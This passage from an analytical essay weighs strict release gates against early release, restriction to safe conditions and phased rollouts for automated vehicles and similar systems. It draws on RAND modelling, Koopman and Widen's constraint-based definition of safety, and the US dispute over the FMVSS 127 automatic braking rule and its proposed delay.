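| What happens under the waiting policy | Lives saved by releasing now | Lives saved by waiting | Slowdown in early adoption that would cancel the difference |
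|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption starts from zero after 13 years | 260,000 | 91,000 | 65% |
| Adoption catches up at once after 13 years | 260,000 | 228,000 | 12% |
| Adoption starts from zero, and the cars improve half as fast until release | 260,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Waiting does a lot of harm if people adopt the cars slowly, and even more if the cars need experience on public roads to improve. It does far less harm if buyers would switch quickly to a much safer car.

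Neither assumption applies well to a release gate. A gate blocks one version of a system that is already in use, and the block often lasts for weeks. Adoption does not start again from zero, and the baseline keeps collecting data. The remaining loss is the candidate's advantage over the baseline during the block. RAND also compared total deaths under two thresholds for overall safety. Its result is a reason not to demand near-perfection on average, but it does not settle whether a developer should accept a loss for one group in exchange for a gain for others.

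### Moving risk onto other people

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, including more than 7,000 pedestrians, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*. With this technology, total deaths would fall to roughly 20,000, but pedestrian deaths would rise to roughly 14,000. Deaths among everyone else would fall from roughly 33,000 to 6,000.

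Koopman and Widen expect some of the people affected to reject that exchange even though net harm falls. They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One could require lower overall risk, while others could limit a particular kind of risk or a pattern of harm to a vulnerable group. They apply the same reasoning to a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction appears clear. Even if a study showed that this prevented rear-end collisions, they think people would still see the car as an unreasonable risk because it breaks traffic law by design. A pass mark for each scenario is one way to test such constraints.

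The objection is strongest when the gains and losses fall on different people. Passengers choose to ride in an automated car and can weigh its risks, while a child crossing the road has no say. In the three-slice example, both groups are pedestrians, so the objection applies mainly to people who walk mostly on unlit roads.

Supporters of early release can reply that human driving also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it. Human drivers kill thousands of pedestrians a year, and a developer who blocks an improvement leaves some pedestrians in danger. Supporters can also object that if every group could veto any update that made it less safe, almost no update would pass. Koopman and Widen leave the choice of constraints to stakeholders and do not explain how large a loss is tolerable or which constraint should take priority when two conflict.

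A constraint need not forbid every loss. A developer can allow losses that stay within a no-regression margin or above an absolute floor, and still refuse to let gains elsewhere excuse larger ones. Identifying a pattern of harm also takes care. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency responders, so the count alone doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there.

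Early failures may also reduce public trust. In October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the pedestrian, lost track of them, and dragged them while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business. But Waymo kept operating and had about 3,000 cars two years after the crash, so the damage seems to have been mostly limited to Cruise.

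In the first row of the RAND-style table, a backlash would have to slow adoption by about two thirds for 30 years before waiting saved as many lives as early release. In the second row, a slowdown of 12% would be enough. The argument from trust is therefore much stronger if people would quickly adopt a safer car that arrived later. The argument also assumes that a strict gate would have caught the failure. Koopman and Widen warn that there may be many road hazards, each so rare that developers will not encounter them all before release. No gate would prevent every early failure, so developers also need to monitor the cars in service and fix the problems they find.

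### Release, delay or restrict

In the three-slice example, the candidate avoids 970 misses per 100,000 pedestrians in daylight and on lit roads, and adds 240 on unlit roads. The developer could release it, hold it back, or release it but have the cars switch to the baseline on unlit roads.

| Choice | Misses elsewhere | Misses on unlit roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (baseline everywhere) | 4,220 | 360 | 4,580 |
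| Release (candidate everywhere) | 3,250 | 600 | 3,850 |
| Restrict (baseline on unlit roads only) | 3,250 | 360 | 3,610 |

Suppose the fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a week and the engineers need eight weeks to fix the loss on unlit roads. Waymo took that long from the first known school-bus case to the last installed fix. Compared with releasing now and installing the fix when it is ready, blocking the release prevents 1,920 misses on unlit roads but adds 7,760 elsewhere, a net increase of 5,840 misses.

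A block can still reduce the total if it makes the fix arrive sooner. After a release, the engineers may move on to other work and leave the problem for months. If they would finish the fix in week W instead of week 8, then by week W the two policies have avoided

block: 970 × (W − 8)

release: 730 × W

The block is the better choice once W exceeds about 32 weeks, roughly four times as long as the fix takes under a block. If a miss on an unlit road does twice as much harm as a miss elsewhere, the threshold falls to about 16 weeks. A strict gate is therefore easier to justify in a company that tends to leave known problems unfixed.

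Restriction beats both alternatives if the car can reliably tell when it is on an unlit road. Let h be the share of unlit encounters in which it correctly uses the baseline, and a the share of other encounters in which it does so needlessly. Then

misses avoided per 100,000 = 970 × (1 − a) − 240 × (1 − h)

If h is 90% and a is 5%, restriction avoids 898 misses, compared with 730 for a full release. Restriction avoids more misses than a full release as long as a is less than about a quarter of h. The unlit slice needs a separate check. A no-regression margin of one percentage point allows at most 30 additional misses among 3,000 unlit pedestrians, so h must be at least 87.5%.

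These figures hold only if pedestrians are about as hard to detect as usual when the car misjudges the lighting, and they may be harder to detect. For example, a bright shop sign could make the car treat a street as lit while someone stands in deep shadow nearby. In such places, the candidate might miss far more than 20% of pedestrians.

Koopman and Widen think it is even harder for an automated car to recognise that it has exceeded its limits than to stop safely afterwards. For example, a system trained on too few people in yellow clothing may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Darkness is easier to recognise, because a car can use a light sensor, a clock and a map of street lamps. But if the candidate fails on pedestrians wearing reflective strips, the developer can't switch to the baseline for them, because the car would have to detect them first.

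Restriction has other drawbacks. The car has to carry both versions, and engineers have to test the switching between them as well as each version alone, because parts that work separately can fail in combination, as in Waymo's school bus case. If no acceptable baseline exists, the developer can bar the car from driving itself on unlit roads, but then the car needs a safe way to stop or reroute. Koopman and Widen cite robotaxis that stopped in traffic to avoid a crash and got in the way of emergency vehicles.

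### How long approvals take

The calculation above depends on the length of the delay, and few public figures exist. Waymo has confirmed that single events have blocked deployments, but not how often this has happened or how long the delays lasted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1, but this is only one case, and the company may have needed some of that time for other work.

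More data comes from ordinary software, where DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys teams about how they release changes. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that teams were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if they needed approval for significant changes from a senior manager or an outside board. It found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

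The survey shows a correlation, which may arise because companies with fragile systems add approvals after failures. Website operators can also undo a bad change within minutes, but a car could hit someone in that time. The finding applies mainly to approval by committee, as at Waymo, and applies less to an automatic test with a fixed pass mark, which can produce a result within hours if the test cases already exist.

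### Limiting exposure instead of blocking

In a phased rollout, the developer installs the candidate on a small part of the fleet and expands if nothing goes wrong. With 1% of the fleet in the three-slice example, the candidate would add about 2.4 misses a week on unlit roads instead of 240. But a small first stage is slow to reveal a loss in a rare situation. Those cars would meet only about 30 unlit pedestrians a week, so collecting the roughly 260 cases needed to detect the rise in the miss rate from 12% to 20% would take almost nine weeks, compared with less than one week for 10% of the fleet. People would also have to label recordings from those cars to find the pedestrians the detector missed.

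A mileage limit can tie the size of each stage to the evidence so far. Suppose a car has stopped correctly for 300 school buses in representative tests, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%. If the developer accepts at most one expected failure at that rate, the fleet can meet 100 buses before the next review. After 100 correct stops, the total is 400, the bound falls to 0.75%, and the next stage can cover 133 buses. Eight stages without a failure bring the total to about 3,000 and the bound to about 0.1%. The calculation only works if the software stays the same, because a new version might fail where the old one did not.

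Favarò and colleagues describe approvals tied to a particular vehicle, set of conditions, list of places and fleet size. Fleet size matters because a rate that produces one collision a year in a small fleet produces many in a large one. Waymo therefore considers the scale it wants to approve when assessing the predicted collision rate.

An expiring waiver allows a release that misses a pass mark, but only until a fixed date. It suits the case above in which the developer would fix the problem quickly if forced to. To force a fix, the waiver needs an automatic consequence when it expires, such as a return to the baseline on the affected roads. If managers can renew it at a meeting, the problem may stay unfixed for as long as it would have without the waiver.

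Developers can also reduce delay by testing in two stages. They run a quick set of cases after every change and keep the full set for versions they intend to release. A quick set with 300 unlit pedestrians per version would usually catch a large rise in the miss rate but not a small one. Anything it misses still faces the full test, so a false pass at this stage causes delay without making the released software less safe. Early detection also makes the cause easier to find. If 50 changes have accumulated before the full test fails, engineers need about six rounds of testing to find the cause, even if they halve the list of possible causes each time.

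### The US rule on braking for pedestrians in the dark

Carmakers and regulators are having a similar argument over Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024. The standard works as a release gate for whole cars because carmakers can't sell new cars that don't comply.

FMVSS 127 covers new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. According to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*, a car must not touch the vehicle ahead in any of the listed tests and must also avoid a collision in the pedestrian tests, so slowing down is not enough to pass. IIHS, by contrast, gives partial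 credit for speed reductions in its night test.

A no-contact rule requires a very reliable system. A car that avoids the dummy in 95% of runs would get through 20 independent runs without contact only about 36% of the time. Engineers can improve the odds by making the car brake earlier and on weaker evidence, but then it will also brake more often when it doesn't need to.

NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of about $354 million a year, or $23 per vehicle. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals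 and corrected an error in a test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but refused the manufacturers' other requests. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request.

IIHS president David Harkey, by contrast, welcomed the darkness requirement but called the long wait until September 2029 unnecessary, as Carrier Management (2024) reports. In *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), IIHS had used its tests of the Toyota C-HR to argue that systems that work in the dark were possible. The car's results show that a carmaker can build a useful night system, but not that every carmaker can avoid all contact at federal test speeds.

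On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as done. NHTSA said that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests, and it asked for data on false braking. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, the agency warns that carmakers may be unable to certify some vehicles, which they then could not sell.

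Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially odd because the government is also speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), would set the deadline no later than 1 September 2029.

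At 360 lives a year, a two-year postponement would lead to about 720 more deaths if every carmaker could have met the old date and none improved its cars before the new one. Neither is likely, so the real number is probably lower. Carmakers have already fitted some form of automatic braking to nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary commitment, which IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes as complete. The federal dispute is about how well these systems must work.

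The argument for more time resembles RAND's. If the standard kept new cars off the market or made them much more expensive, people would drive older cars with weaker braking systems for longer. Harkey told Axios that he worries about people keeping older cars because new ones cost too much, though he blames the high prices on convenience features, not safety equipment.

NHTSA's November proposal would delay every braking requirement by two years, including any that most cars already meet. NHTSA could instead phase the requirements in, which would let carmakers start with the models that are ready. NHTSA (2025) proposed a similar schedule for crash data recorders, with 25% of a manufacturer's vehicles complying in the first year, then 50%, 75% and finally all of them. NHTSA could also keep the 2029 date for the daylight pedestrian tests and postpone only the tests that current cars struggle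 to pass.
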